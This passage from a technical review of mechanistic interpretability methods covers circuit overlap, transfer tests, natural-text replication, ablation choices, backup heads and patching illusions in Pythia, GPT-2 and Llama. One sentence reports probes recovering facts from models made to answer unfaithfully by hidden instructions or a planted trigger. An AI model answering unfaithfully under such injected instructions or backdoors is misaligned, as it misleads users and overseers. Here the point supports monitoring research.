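| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.122 | 0.099 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.304 | 0.282 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.450 | 0.434 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.513 | 0.485 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.756 | 0.733 |

The "band-specific" connections helped 81% to 97% as much on the other bands as on their own. The same number of random connections raised accuracy by at most 0.03. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues call this pattern phantom specialization because the circuits that look specialised do not have specialised functions.

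They attribute the difference between the circuits to redundancy. Suppose two connections carry the same information and either one is enough. If removing the first changes the output by slightly less than the threshold on prompts with common tokens, the search removes it and has to keep the second. If the change is slightly more than the threshold on prompts with rare tokens, the search keeps the first and can remove the second. The two circuits then differ even though the model did the same thing on both prompt sets.

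Repeating the extraction within a band supports this explanation. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three circuits from the same band, yet each circuit was about as accurate on another extraction's test prompts as on its own. Across the five models, 57% to 82% of the core connections recurred in all three extractions, but only 1% to 2% of the band-specific ones did, so most of the connections that seemed specific to a band were not stable within it.

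The circuits were not fully interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92.1% accuracy on the more common tokens, but circuits from the more common bands reached only 71.7% on the rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to size, since the circuits for rare tokens were larger. Consistent with that explanation, in a second task, subject–verb agreement, the circuits for rare words were not consistently larger and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

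### Scoring connections or whole components

Researchers can score the same circuit in two ways. In edge-level scoring, only the connections (edges) in the circuit keep their original activations. In source-level scoring, a component with at least one connection in the circuit keeps all its outgoing connections. If a head sends output to 100 later components and the circuit includes three of these connections, edge-level scoring preserves three and source-level scoring preserves all 100.

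Makou and colleagues found that the core's accuracy was between 0.12 and 0.62 when scored at edge level, and between 0.51 and 0.99 at source level. The difference grew from 22 percentage points in the smallest model to 85 in the largest. Miller and colleagues had found a related mismatch when they ablated connections instead of whole heads in the indirect object circuit.

The choice between edge-level and source-level scoring affects comparisons between circuits as well as single scores. Source-level scoring treats two circuits as the same if they use the same heads, even when the connections between those heads are entirely different. The circuits will then transfer perfectly to each other's prompts, whether or not the selected connections have the same function. Makou and colleagues recommend edge-level scores as the main result and treat source-level scores as an upper bound.

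### Could the tests have found a real difference?

A failure to find different mechanisms means little if the method could not have found them. Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A token at the start of each prompt tells the model whether to copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules, and in six of these the rules depended on different parts of the model. Ablating the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not recall from the table, while ablating the MLPs in the same layers did the reverse.

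The researchers then ran their usual procedure on these six models. The average overlap across extractions was 0.789 for circuits for the same rule and 0.211 for circuits for different rules, compared with 0.141 expected from their sizes alone. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The procedure can thus detect a large difference between mechanisms. But the researchers built this difference into the task, and it separates attention heads from MLPs. They say the result does not show whether the procedure would detect mechanisms that compete naturally in a pretrained model.

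In another test, Makou and colleagues replaced the residual stream vector at the final token with one from a prompt in another band and checked whether the model gave that prompt's target. Models with more than 70 million parameters did so at least 94% of the time, and replacements between bands worked about as well as replacements within one. These figures come from the layer where the replacement worked best, which was in roughly the last fifth of each model. A vector that late may already contain the answer, in which case the replacement would work however the model had found it. The result is therefore stronger evidence about the format of the answer than about the steps before it.

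A small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points also remained on the same band. It disappeared when the researchers set activations to zero instead of replacing them, so they attribute it to the replacement method. However, zeroing reduced the larger models to near-chance accuracy, which left little room for any advantage to appear. When they used averages, the band-specific connections in Pythia-1.4b helped only 66% as much on other bands as on their own, although the difference was not statistically significant.

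The study covers one model family, two tasks and one way of varying the prompts. Its search makes a single decision about each connection for all token positions, so it would miss a mechanism that used the same connections at different positions. It would also miss a mechanism that sent different signals along the same connections. Token frequency did have some effect on processing, as the models settled on their final prediction in later layers when the tokens were rare. The researchers could not identify why.

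### Whether the two findings conflict

Makou and colleagues changed how common the tokens were but left the useful information in the same place, so the model could copy rare and common words by the same steps. Reversing the names in an indirect object prompt changes the information that identifies the answer, because "the second name" is right in one order and wrong in the other. A model could therefore reasonably use different cues for the two orders.

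Some changes to a prompt's structure affect the mechanism and others don't, so the distinction isn't simply between structure and frequency. Makou and colleagues also changed the structure of the copying prompts by removing the ten filler words. Circuits for the two versions had an overlap of only 0.539 but transferred almost as well as circuits for different bands. By contrast, circuits failed to transfer in either direction for seven of Rai and colleagues' 136 pairs of prompt variants.

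The two studies also measured different things. The prompt-specific circuits include the signal on each connection, and those signals could differ between two circuits that Makou and colleagues would count as identical. Makou and colleagues tested function, which the clustering did not. Their results are a reason to run transfer tests on the clusters of indirect object circuits before concluding that GPT-2 small has a separate mechanism for each name order, though they are not evidence that it has only one mechanism.

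### Many circuits for one task

A search can find different circuits even when the prompts stay the same. Chen and colleagues found their two indirect object circuits by running a search twice and penalising the second run for choosing connections from the first. They then used this method to find 20 circuits, which were right on 99.6% of prompts on average. Only 11 connections appeared in all 20 circuits, out of 7,382 that appeared in at least one. Without the penalty, circuits from runs that differed only in their random starting points had just 20 connections in common, out of 6,560.

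Other search methods had the same problem. One gave different circuits when the researchers changed the order in which it tested the heads within a layer, and another did so when they changed only the names in the prompts.

Chen and colleagues conclude that a model has several distinct mechanisms for a task, which share few connections and are all active at once, but their own results leave room for doubt. When they removed the first of the two circuits from GPT-2, accuracy fell to 46.2%, about what guessing between two names would give. Yet the remaining model still contained all but 96 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections, and that circuit gets every prompt right in isolation. If the second circuit were an independent mechanism in the intact model, the model should have kept working, unless the 96 shared connections were essential or other parts of the model interfered. A search can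 evidently find many sets of connections that can do the task, but this doesn't show that the model uses each of them.

How many circuits pass also depends on how much of the model's output they have to reproduce. With one method, the lowest overlap between indirect object circuits found from different starting points was 0.064 when a circuit only had to choose the right name, and 0.34 when it had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Part of the variety among circuits therefore comes from using a lenient test.

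Chen and colleagues found that three connections, which lead from the input through the first MLP and one attention head to the output, were enough to choose the right name 86.7% of the time. When they removed these connections from circuits they had already found for the two name orders together, average accuracy fell to 52.3%. When they instead barred the search from using any of the three, it found no circuit for both orders with an accuracy above 80%, but it still found small circuits that worked well for each order separately. The three connections seemed indispensable only because the prompt set mixed the orders.

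### Parts that every task uses

High overlap can mislead as easily as low overlap. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) searched for circuits for six tasks in five models, including addition, indirect objects and school science questions. They compared the damage to a task from ablating its own circuit with the average damage from ablating the other five tasks' circuits. When the circuits were made up of heads and whole MLPs, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more. A second search method gave a difference of 5.4 points. Ablating random sets of the same size and composition usually did less harm, so most of these circuits contained important parts, but those parts were important for almost all the tasks.

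In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLPs. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) likewise found every MLP in every circuit it studied. Excluding the parts common to all tasks shrank the circuits to half their size or less but did not change which circuits overlapped most, so a ranking of overlaps can be informative even when the values are inflated.

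Li and Subramani found much larger differences between tasks when they used individual MLP neurons as the parts. Removing a task's own circuit then reduced performance on it by 27 to 29 points more than removing another task's circuit did. But the neurons that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's prompts typically made up only about 4% of the circuit for any one prompt. Circuits made of large parts were instead stable across prompts but not specific to a task.

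Circuit overlap depended more on the search method than on the task. Two methods applied to the same task gave circuits with an average overlap of 0.23, whereas one of these methods applied to different tasks gave 0.56. Overlap alone could therefore make addition and indirect objects seem to have more in common than two analyses of addition. High overlap also doesn't guarantee that one task's circuit will work on another task. In *Circuit Compositions*, the circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting the items in a string overlapped more than most, but did worse on one another's tasks than other circuits did.

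### Checks for a claim of "different mechanism"

The following checks distinguish a difference in mechanism from a difference in what a search happened to select. The example is the two name orders in GPT-2 small.

1. **Repeat the extraction.** Find several circuits for each name order, using fresh prompts each time. The overlap between orders is informative only when compared with the overlap between repeated searches on the same order. Makou and colleagues recommend at least three extractions, or five for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping the connections that most of them select.
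2. **Test transfer in both directions.** Score only the selected connections, and use circuits of similar size. If only the larger circuit transfers, the smaller one may simply be missing connections that both orders use.
3. **Exchange internal states between conditions**, at a point before the model has found the answer. For example, take the signal that head 8.6 writes at the final "to" in a prompt that names the subject first, and insert it into "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". If the signal means "second item in a pair", head 9.9 should shift its attention to "John", which is the wrong answer. If it means "the name that occurs once", the head should continue to attend to "Mary".
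4. **Run a positive control.** Apply the same procedure to a model or task where separate evidence shows that the mechanisms differ, and report the smallest difference that the tests could detect. A claim that two mechanisms are the same depends on this check most of all. In the copying study, the transfer test could reliably detect an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, and anything smaller could have gone unnoticed.

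## Repeating the experiment on natural text

A circuit that transfers between templates may still fail on ordinary writing. Testing this requires repeating the original intervention on text that was not generated from a template. Researchers have fallen short of this to different degrees. Some insert filler between templated clauses, others write new sentences by hand or use stories from another dataset, and a few measure what a component does on a web corpus.

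### The procedure

The example below uses an intervention from *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026), a study of indirect object identification, but the numbers are invented. The hypothesis is that the activations at the second mention of the subject make the model more likely to predict the other name.

1. Write down the hypothesis and a numerical prediction before looking at any results. On templates, replacing these activations lowers the logit difference from 3.6 to 0.4, which removes 89% of the model's preference for the right name. The researcher predicts that the same patch will remove at least half of the preference on natural passages. Less than a quarter will count as failure, and anything in between as undecided.
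2. Replace the template with passages, using a selection rule that doesn't depend on the model's activations. One passage introduces Mary and John and ends "John bought bread and two bottles of water and passed one to".
3. Locate the same roles in each passage: both mentions of John, the mention of Mary, and the final token. Search the tokenised text for them instead of counting from the start, and label them before seeing any patching results.
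4. Build the counterfactual. Here the second "John" becomes "Peter", so that no name occurs twice. The altered passage only supplies activations, so it doesn't matter how the model would continue it.
5. Repeat the same patch, with the same layers and the same measure. Report this result before trying other settings.
6. Compare the direction and size of the effect, as well as accuracy.

| | Templates | Natural passages |
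|---|---|---|
| Logit difference before the patch | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Logit difference after the patch | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Change | −3.2 | −0.9 |
| Share of the preference removed | 89% | 75% |

The change on the passages is less than a third of the change on the templates, but the prediction holds because the patch removes most of the preference in both cases. A change of −3.2 on the passages would have given the model a strong preference for the wrong name. The share of the preference removed is the better comparison here, though it becomes unstable when the starting preference is close to zero.

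Measuring only accuracy can make an attention head seem unimportant even when it has a large effect on the logit difference. In the fully trained Pythia-1B, Dahiya and Blondin found the head that most supports the right name and replaced its output with an average. The logit difference fell by 1.59, but the model still preferred the right name on 99% of the prompts. In the smaller Pythia-160M, replacing the corresponding head lowered the logit difference by 2.66 and left accuracy at 78%.

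Estimates of uncertainty also need to account for the resemblance between passages from the same novel. Dahiya and Blondin had the same problem with prompts that share a template. They resampled the templates and then the prompts within each template, so that their intervals reflect differences between templates. With a corpus, a researcher can resample documents and then the passages within each document. Resampling by group works badly when there are few groups. Dahiya and Blondin had only three or four groups of templates in these tests, so they also reported intervals that ignore the grouping by template.

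### Filler between the clauses

The smallest step away from a template is to keep its clauses and insert other text between them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues did this to test their account of entity binding, in which a model combines a positional, a lexical and a reflexive mechanism. They prepared 1,000 filler sentences and inserted them between the groups of a list, as in "Ann loves ale, this is a known fact, Joe loves jam". They then repeated their patch at the final token with increasing amounts of filler, up to 500 tokens between groups, or about 10,000 tokens in the whole prompt.

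In Gemma 2 2B, on a task about which object is in which box, the pattern stayed much the same as filler text expanded the prompt to ten times its original length. With more filler, the lexical mechanism determined fewer answers and the positional mechanism determined slightly more. The share of answers that no single mechanism explains also rose slightly, and these answers still clustered around the position that the patch had inserted.

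Averaging over the whole list hides a larger change. On short prompts, the positional signal was strong at both ends of the list and weak only in the middle. At 10,000 tokens, it had almost disappeared in the first half, except for the first group, but remained stronger in the second half. The model may still use the same three mechanisms, but a researcher could not use the weights from short prompts to predict its answers on very long ones. The formula's average score of 0.95 came from prompts without filler.

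Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that the fading signals may explain why models often overlook information in the middle of long texts. To test this, one would have to check whether models make more errors in unpatched runs for groups with weak signals.

The filler was also easier than ordinary text. The researchers wrote it to contain nothing a model would need to track, so "this is a known fact" introduces no other person who might love jam. Real paragraphs mention other people and objects, and often refer to the same person by name in one sentence and by a pronoun in the next. The experiment therefore tests the effect of distance and irrelevant words, but not of competing candidates. Adding filler about other people's tastes would test the effect of competitors while keeping the original clauses.

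### Sentences written by hand

Dahiya and Blondin changed the sentences themselves in a study of how indirect object identification develops during training. Early on, Pythia models prefer the name that occurs twice, which is the wrong one. After 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, Pythia-160M preferred the right name on only 31.7% of the templated prompts. By the end of training, it did so almost every time.

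To test what role the second mention plays, they patched the residual stream there with activations from a prompt in which a third person, such as Alice, gives the drink. In the early model, this raised the logit difference from −0.753 to +0.200, so the original activations had been pushing the model towards the wrong name. In the fully trained model, the same patch lowered the difference from +3.790 to −0.333, so the model had come to depend on the information at that position to favour the correct name.

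They then wrote sentences with varied syntax, checked that each name was a single token and that one name occurred twice, and located the second mention separately in each sentence. They kept 34 prompts and applied the patch at the same layers as before. The table shows 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Right name preferred early in training | Effect of the patch early in training | Effect at the end of training |
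|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 2.9% | +0.882 [0.626, 1.164] | −2.150 [−2.912, −1.391] |
| Pythia-410M | 14.7% | +0.344 [0.165, 0.545] | −3.899 [−4.330, −3.475] |
| Pythia-1B | 14.7% | +0.403 [0.292, 0.528] | −1.565 [−2.254, −0.911] |

The effect was in the predicted direction in all six cases. This is good evidence that the reversal doesn't depend on the original templates, but weaker evidence about the mechanism. A patch that destroyed the model's preference would move the logit difference towards zero, raising negative values and lowering positive ones. The effect would therefore change sign during training regardless of what information the patch removed.

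On the templates, Dahiya and Blondin controlled for this by replacing activations with random vectors of the same length at four positions in the sentence. At the second mention of the subject, the effect changed from +0.920 early in training to −4.126 at the end. It was negative both times at the indirect object and positive both times at the first mention of the subject. Among the positions they tested, the effect reversed only at the second mention. They report no such comparison for the hand-written sentences, where it would have been just as useful.

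The size of the effect is also hard to interpret. In the fully trained Pythia-160M, the patch changed the logit difference by −2.150 on the hand-written prompts, about half the change of −4.123 on the templates. On the templates, it removed the whole preference. It may have done the same on the hand-written prompts if the logit difference there started at about 2, but Dahiya and Blondin give only the change.

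With hand-written prompts, Dahiya and Blondin repeated only one of their experiments, which tests the role of one position in the sentence. On templates, they had also identified heads that copy the repeated name and a head that later suppresses it, but they did not test this account on the hand-written prompts. They describe broader natural text as a separate question.

They also tried a method for scoring multi-token names, which are common in natural text. On 120 templated prompts with two-token names, they added the log probabilities of each name's tokens and compared the totals for the two people. Pythia-160M gave the correct person's name the higher total on 7.5% of the prompts after 2,000 training steps and on 93.3% at the end of training. They did not patch the model on these prompts, because replacing activations while it produces a multi-token name would require a separate procedure.

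### Stories from another dataset

A researcher can use a dataset that other people built for another purpose instead of writing new text. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied how Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers questions about what characters believe. In their templated stories, called CausalToM, two people each fill a container with a drink. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. If neither can see the other, the model should answer that Carla believes the cup contains coffee and that her belief about the bottle's contents is unknown.

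Prakash and colleagues hypothesised that the model labels each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind. When it reaches the question, it first retrieves the label of the right drink and then uses this label as a pointer to retrieve the drink itself. They tested the last step by patching the vector at the final token from a story in which the answer is the first drink, "tea":

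- If the vector contains a pointer to the first drink, the model should answer "beer", the first drink in the original story.
- If it contains the finished answer, the model should answer "tea".

The first prediction is demanding because "beer" is the right answer to neither question. Both came true, in different layers.

Prakash and colleagues then turned to BigToM, a benchmark of stories about true and false beliefs. These stories are less uniform and don't come in pairs that differ in one feature, so the researchers paired completely different stories. In one pair, the answer to the original question was "almond milk", the second of two possibilities, after "oat milk". The answer in the other story was "thrilling plot", the first possibility. A pointer from that story should therefore make the model answer "oat milk", while a finished answer should make it say "thrilling plot".

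| What the vector at the final token contains | Layers in CausalToM | Layers in BigToM |
|---|---|---|
| A pointer to the first or second possibility | 34 to 52 | 33 to 51 |
| The answer itself | After 56 | After 59 |

The close match between the layers is good evidence for the hypothesis. The two stories in a pair had no drink or plot in common, so shared vocabulary can't explain the pointer result. But each story has only two possible answers, so a signal meaning "choose the other one" would produce the same answers as a pointer to the first. Patching between stories whose answers have the same position would distinguish the two explanations, because a pointer should then leave the answer unchanged.

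Prakash and colleagues also found similar results for the character named in the question and for sentences that state whether one character can see another. However, they could not repeat some experiments on BigToM, including the one in which they had exchanged the labels stored at the two drinks, so the evidence for how the model links a character, an object and a drink still comes from templates. They call the results on BigToM preliminary.

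#### The same information in different directions

One result did not carry over. Besides replacing whole vectors, Prakash and colleagues had looked for the particular directions in the vector that hold the pointer. They recorded activations from 500 examples, extracted the main directions in which these vary, and trained a filter on 80 examples to select the directions that matter. They could then replace only that part of the vector:

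new vector = P · (counterfactual vector) + (I − P) · (original vector)

P keeps the part of a vector that lies along the selected directions, and I − P keeps the rest. The pointer at the final token had the same meaning in both datasets, but the directions that encoded it differed significantly.

The outcome of a natural-text test can depend on how specific the hypothesis is. The BigToM results supported the hypothesis that the final token holds a pointer in the middle layers, but not the hypothesis that the pointer lies along the directions found on the templates. A researcher who had patched only those directions might have seen little effect and concluded that the model had no pointer. It is safer to patch the whole vector first, and to search for the directions again on the new text if that patch works but the narrower one fails. A successful patch of the whole vector can't show that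 the mechanism's details are the same on both kinds of text, because it transfers everything the vector contains.

### Reading information from rewritten stories

In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025) report directions that did carry over from templates to other text. They trained classifiers on simple English templates only, to read facts from a model's activations. Given "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", the method identifies each name and occupation at its token, then matches them using directions in which the activations of linked words are similar. It outputs a list of statements such as "Greg works as a nurse". The classifiers also worked on versions of the same texts rewritten as short stories or translated into Spanish.

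The two results are compatible. Feng and colleagues looked at the words that introduce the facts, while Prakash and colleagues looked at the final token, where the model computes its answer. The rewritten stories also expressed the same kinds of facts as the templates, drawn from a limited set, whereas BigToM was a separate dataset with stories about different subjects.

A classifier can show that a model's activations contain some information, but patching is needed to test whether the model uses it. Feng and colleagues tested models that answered unfaithfully because of hidden instructions in the text, a deliberately planted trigger, or gender bias. The classifiers still recovered the facts stated in the text, although the models' answers did not reflect them. If a classifier trained on templates works on stories, the information is probably stored in a similar way in both, but a researcher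 still has to intervene to find out whether the answer depends on it.

### One attention head on web text

The studies described so far start with a task and look for it in other text. *Copy Suppression* (2023) instead starts with one attention head, head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, and examines what it does across a corpus. It is one of the negative name mover heads, which lower the probability of the right answer in the indirect object task.

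The proposed general function is copy suppression. When the model is about to predict a word that has already occurred in the text, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's score. Lowering the score of "Mary" is then a special case. The study tested this in three steps:

1. It examined what the head writes. The head suppresses the prediction of 84.70% of the tokens it attends to.
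2. It examined where the head attends. For 95.72% of the model's vocabulary, the head attends to the token that the model is currently predicting.
3. It ablated everything the head does except these two functions. On OpenWebText, a corpus of web pages, this preserved 76.9% of the head's effect.

The third result shows that most of this head's effect on running text from web pages fits the same description. This answers the worry that a component found on narrow prompts may mainly do something else. The remaining 23.1% of the effect may come from other functions or from cases that the description covers imperfectly.

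The 76.9% figure describes a single head, so it is not comparable with the faithfulness of a circuit. It also does not show that GPT-2 small uses the indirect object circuit to choose names on web pages. To test that, researchers would need to repeat the circuit experiment on passages that contain the pattern.

### Predicting mistakes on altered prompts

If a hypothesis describes how a model gets the right answer, it should help predict when the model will fail. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For indirect object identification, they used the hypothesis that the model represents whether the answer is the first or the second name. They had already located this information in the model on ordinary prompts. For each new prompt, the method works as follows:

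1. Run the model on the new prompt and store the part of its internal state that should hold "first" or "second".
2. Insert it into several ordinary prompts that the model answers correctly.
3. Check whether the answers follow it. If the new prompt calls for the first name, each patched prompt should produce its own first name.
4. The more often this happens, the more likely the model's answer to the new prompt is to be right.

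Huang and colleagues measured success by how often a right answer receives a higher score than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they changed the language of the names, the model's accuracy fell from 98% to 83%. The method reached 0.997 on these prompts. The model's own confidence in its answer reached at most 0.767, compared with up to 0.935 on ordinary prompts. A classifier that read the final token of the prompt fell from 0.822 to 0.607.

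They tried ten such changes, including rewording, typing errors and distracting text, across five tasks, and the method was the best predictor in eight of the ten. It did less well where researchers know little about the mechanism. For example, on unaltered multiple-choice questions about many subjects, it scored 0.785, while the model's confidence scored 0.810.

The result for names in another language suggests that the model usually still computes the position of the answer when it answers correctly, and that it often fails because this information is missing or unusable. This supports the idea that a mechanism can persist on unfamiliar inputs. But the experiment used altered prompts rather than corpus passages, and the researchers chose changes that made the model less accurate.

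Huang and colleagues found that patching some information in earlier layers strongly affected the output, but that this information poorly predicted whether the answer was right. They think the model computes it easily whether its answer is right or wrong. If such a patch works on natural text, it confirms an early step of the mechanism but provides little evidence about the steps where the model might fail.

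### Interpreting a weaker effect

A patch often has a smaller effect on natural text than on templates. In another invented example, it removes 89% of the preference on templates and 40% on corpus passages. The mechanism may have changed, but there are at least three other explanations to rule out:

| Possible explanation | Control | Expected result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Noisier measurement | Use more passages, and compare the result with template samples of the original size | The intervals are wide, and the effect may approach 89% in the larger sample |
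| Wrong tokens or layers | Check the labels by hand, and patch neighbouring tokens and layers | The missing effect appears at another position or layer |
| Harder task | Compare passages with templates on which the model's preference is equally weak | The patch is similarly weak on those templates |
| Changed mechanism | Search for components that matter on the passages, then test them on both kinds of text | Other components matter on the passages but not on the templates |

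Noise makes an average less certain, but not necessarily smaller. If the 40% comes from 34 passages and its interval runs from 5% to 75%, it is not yet clearly different from, say, 70%. The average can also hide two groups, as it did with fact recall. If the patch removes 80% of the preference on half the passages and nothing on the other half, and the average preference is the same in both, the total is again 40%. The effect is therefore worth plotting for every passage.

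Labelling errors lower the average measured effect. If the researcher marks the wrong token in 30% of the passages and the patch does nothing there, a true effect of 89% appears as about 62%. The researcher should therefore check a random sample of the labels, especially where a name has several tokens or a pronoun replaces it.

The right layer to patch can also differ between templated and natural text. In the belief experiments, the vector at the final token contained the answer after layer 56 for the templated stories but only after layer 59 for BigToM. A patch at layer 58 would have transferred the answer on the templates but might have failed on BigToM, even though the model performed the same steps. To handle differences between models, Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched one layer at a time and chose the last layer at which the patch did not yet copy the finished answer. The same search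 can be repeated for each kind of text. Dahiya and Blondin tested four bands of layers in a separately trained version of Pythia-160M. The patch raised the logit difference by 0.388 to 0.447 in the first three bands, but by only 0.133 in the last.

If the task is harder on the passages, the model may use the same mechanism less successfully. An unclear reference or a third person in the scene can weaken the model's preference for the correct answer even before any patching. A useful control is to make the templates harder in the same way, for example by adding a third person, and check whether the effect falls to a similar level. Results should also be reported separately for passages the model gets right and passages it gets wrong. If the effect is as strong as on templates when the model is right and absent when it is wrong, the mechanism probably still explains the model's successes.

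Patching between the two kinds of text can narrow things down further. Huang and colleagues inserted information from altered prompts into ordinary ones, and a researcher can do the same with a corpus passage and a template, in both directions:

| Passage into template | Template into passage | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The model computes and uses the same signal on both |
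| Works | Fails | The passage produces the signal, but the model relies on something else there |
| Fails | Works | The model can use the signal in the passage, but doesn't produce it there |
| Fails | Fails | The mechanism, the position or the way the signal is stored differs |

The result in the last row still doesn't establish that the mechanism changed, because the pointer in the belief experiments kept its meaning while its directions changed. To support that claim, the researcher has to find which components produce the preference on the passages. If ablating a different set of heads removes most of the preference there but has no effect on templates, and ablating the original heads has the opposite pattern, then the model relies on different heads for the two kinds of text. The original patch should then have only a small effect on the passages.

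## Checking that the intervention keeps the model in its normal range

An intervention can put the model into an internal state that no prompt would produce, even when the prompt is natural text and every inserted value comes from an ordinary run. Suppose a component outputs two numbers, and on natural inputs the pair always lies within a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). One prompt gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). If a researcher combines the first number from the first prompt with the second number from the second prompt, the result is (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre.

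In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that patching single coordinates eventually produces activations outside the natural set, for almost any shape of that set except a box whose sides line up with the coordinates. They also tested three common kinds of intervention in real models, and all three produced activations that differed measurably from natural ones. This shows that interventions commonly put models in unusual states, but it doesn't show that the experiments' conclusions were wrong.

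### Choosing a replacement

The four usual replacements carry different risks:

| Replacement | What it removes | How it can create an unusual state |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Everything the component contributes, including any constant part | The component may never output anything close to zero |
| Random noise | The information in the activation | Noise changes the activation in directions in which it rarely varies |
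| Average over many prompts | Whatever varies between those prompts | The average may fall between the values that actually occur |
| Value from another prompt (resampling) | Whatever differs between the two prompts | The value may not fit the rest of the run |

In an invented example, a head outputs about +3 on questions and −3 on statements. Replacing its output with zero or with its average then inserts the same value, which the head never produces. Resampling inserts +3 or −3, which are both normal outputs, but inserting +3 on a statement may conflict with other components that still indicate a statement.

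Resampling is the safest choice for a single component, though the result depends on which prompt supplies the value. Averages are more stable but can mislead. In S2 hacking, for example, averages replaced a signal that competed with the right answer.

An average also reflects whatever its prompts have in common, so an average taken from templates can mislead a researcher who uses it on natural text. Suppose one number in a head's output indicates how likely the next word is to be a name. It averages 5 on indirect object templates, which all stop just before a name, and 1 on newspaper text. If the researcher ablates the head on a newspaper paragraph by replacing its output with the template average, this number rises from about 1 to 5. The researcher meant to remove information but has also added a signal that a name is coming. If the model then assigns names a higher probability, the researcher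 may wrongly conclude that the head normally suppresses them.

The average should therefore come from natural passages, at positions with the same role as the one under study. An average over all positions would mix the ends of sentences with the middles of words. The opposite mismatch can also occur. Feucht and colleagues, for example, used averages over ordinary documents to ablate heads on artificial lists. A simple control is to run the ablation with both averages. If the results differ, part of the measured effect comes from the replacement and not from losing the head.

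### Backup components

Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small has backup heads that take over when its name mover heads are ablated. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the ablation's effect these backups hide. Ablating the three main name mover heads changed the logit difference by only 0.28 from its starting value of 2.57, but ablating them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

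On natural text, a researcher who ablated the three main heads and saw little change might conclude that the model doesn't use them there. Testing the backups one at a time in the intact model would not reveal the mistake, because a backup that is still inactive looks the same as an irrelevant head. Gong and colleagues therefore measure each head's effect twice:

growth = effect of ablating the head after removing the main heads − effect of ablating it in the intact model

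If ablating a backup head has an effect of 0.01 in the intact model and 0.60 after the main heads are removed, the effect grows by 0.59. Ablating an irrelevant head might have an effect of 0.01 in both cases, so the growth is 0.

They evaluated this score by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen backup head scores higher than a randomly chosen other head. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value below 0.5 means the score tends to rank other heads above backup heads. Growth had an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score computed from the intact model. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage at similar depths, the AUROC fell to about 0.40. The backups therefore respond to the loss of these particular heads rather than to damage in general.

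Gong and colleagues removed the main heads while holding the backups at their outputs from the intact model, to confirm that the heads they had found cause the recovery. The logit difference then fell sharply. Freezing the backups gives a better estimate of what the main heads contribute, but it creates another combination of activations that the model may never produce on its own.

A backup that is completely inactive on natural inputs is a hidden pathway. Backups conceal the contribution of a component that the model uses, while other hidden pathways make a component seem important when the model doesn't rely on it.

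### How a patch can create its own pathway

Suppose a component's activation consists of two numbers. The first differs between two kinds of prompt but has no effect on later layers. The second is 0 on every natural input, but any other value would affect later layers. The activation is (−1, 0) on the original prompt and (1, 0) on the counterfactual prompt.

For a single direction v, the partial patch from the belief experiments becomes:

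patched = original + (v · counterfactual − v · original) v

Here v is a vector of length 1, and v · x measures how far the activation x extends along v. For the diagonal direction v = (0.71, 0.71), v · x is 0.71 for the counterfactual activation and −0.71 for the original, a difference of 1.41. The patch therefore adds 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71), or (1, 1), to the original activation.

| What the researcher patches | Activation after the patch | Effect on later layers |
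|---|---|---|
| The first number | (1, 0) | None |
| The second number | (−1, 0) | None |
| Both numbers | (1, 0) | None |
| The diagonal direction | (0, 1) | They respond to the second number |

Only the diagonal patch has any effect. The first number differs between the prompts and the second influences later layers, so a patch along the diagonal uses the difference in the first to change the second. If the output changes as predicted, a researcher may conclude that the diagonal carries the information, even though the component has no influence on the output when the model runs on natural inputs.

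Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) call this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* and argue that it is likely to occur in MLPs. An MLP in GPT-2 small computes 3,072 neuron activations, then converts them into the 768 numbers it adds to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of these activations therefore have no effect on the MLP's output, and the two kinds of prompt can differ along those dimensions.

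They tested this on indirect object prompts that differed only in the order of the first two names. They found directions with distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until patching along it makes the model give the answer the hypothesis predicts. They searched the neurons of an MLP that Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little, and the residual stream just after that MLP. The table shows how much of the logit difference each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name, which is the intended effect of the patch.

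| What they patched | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

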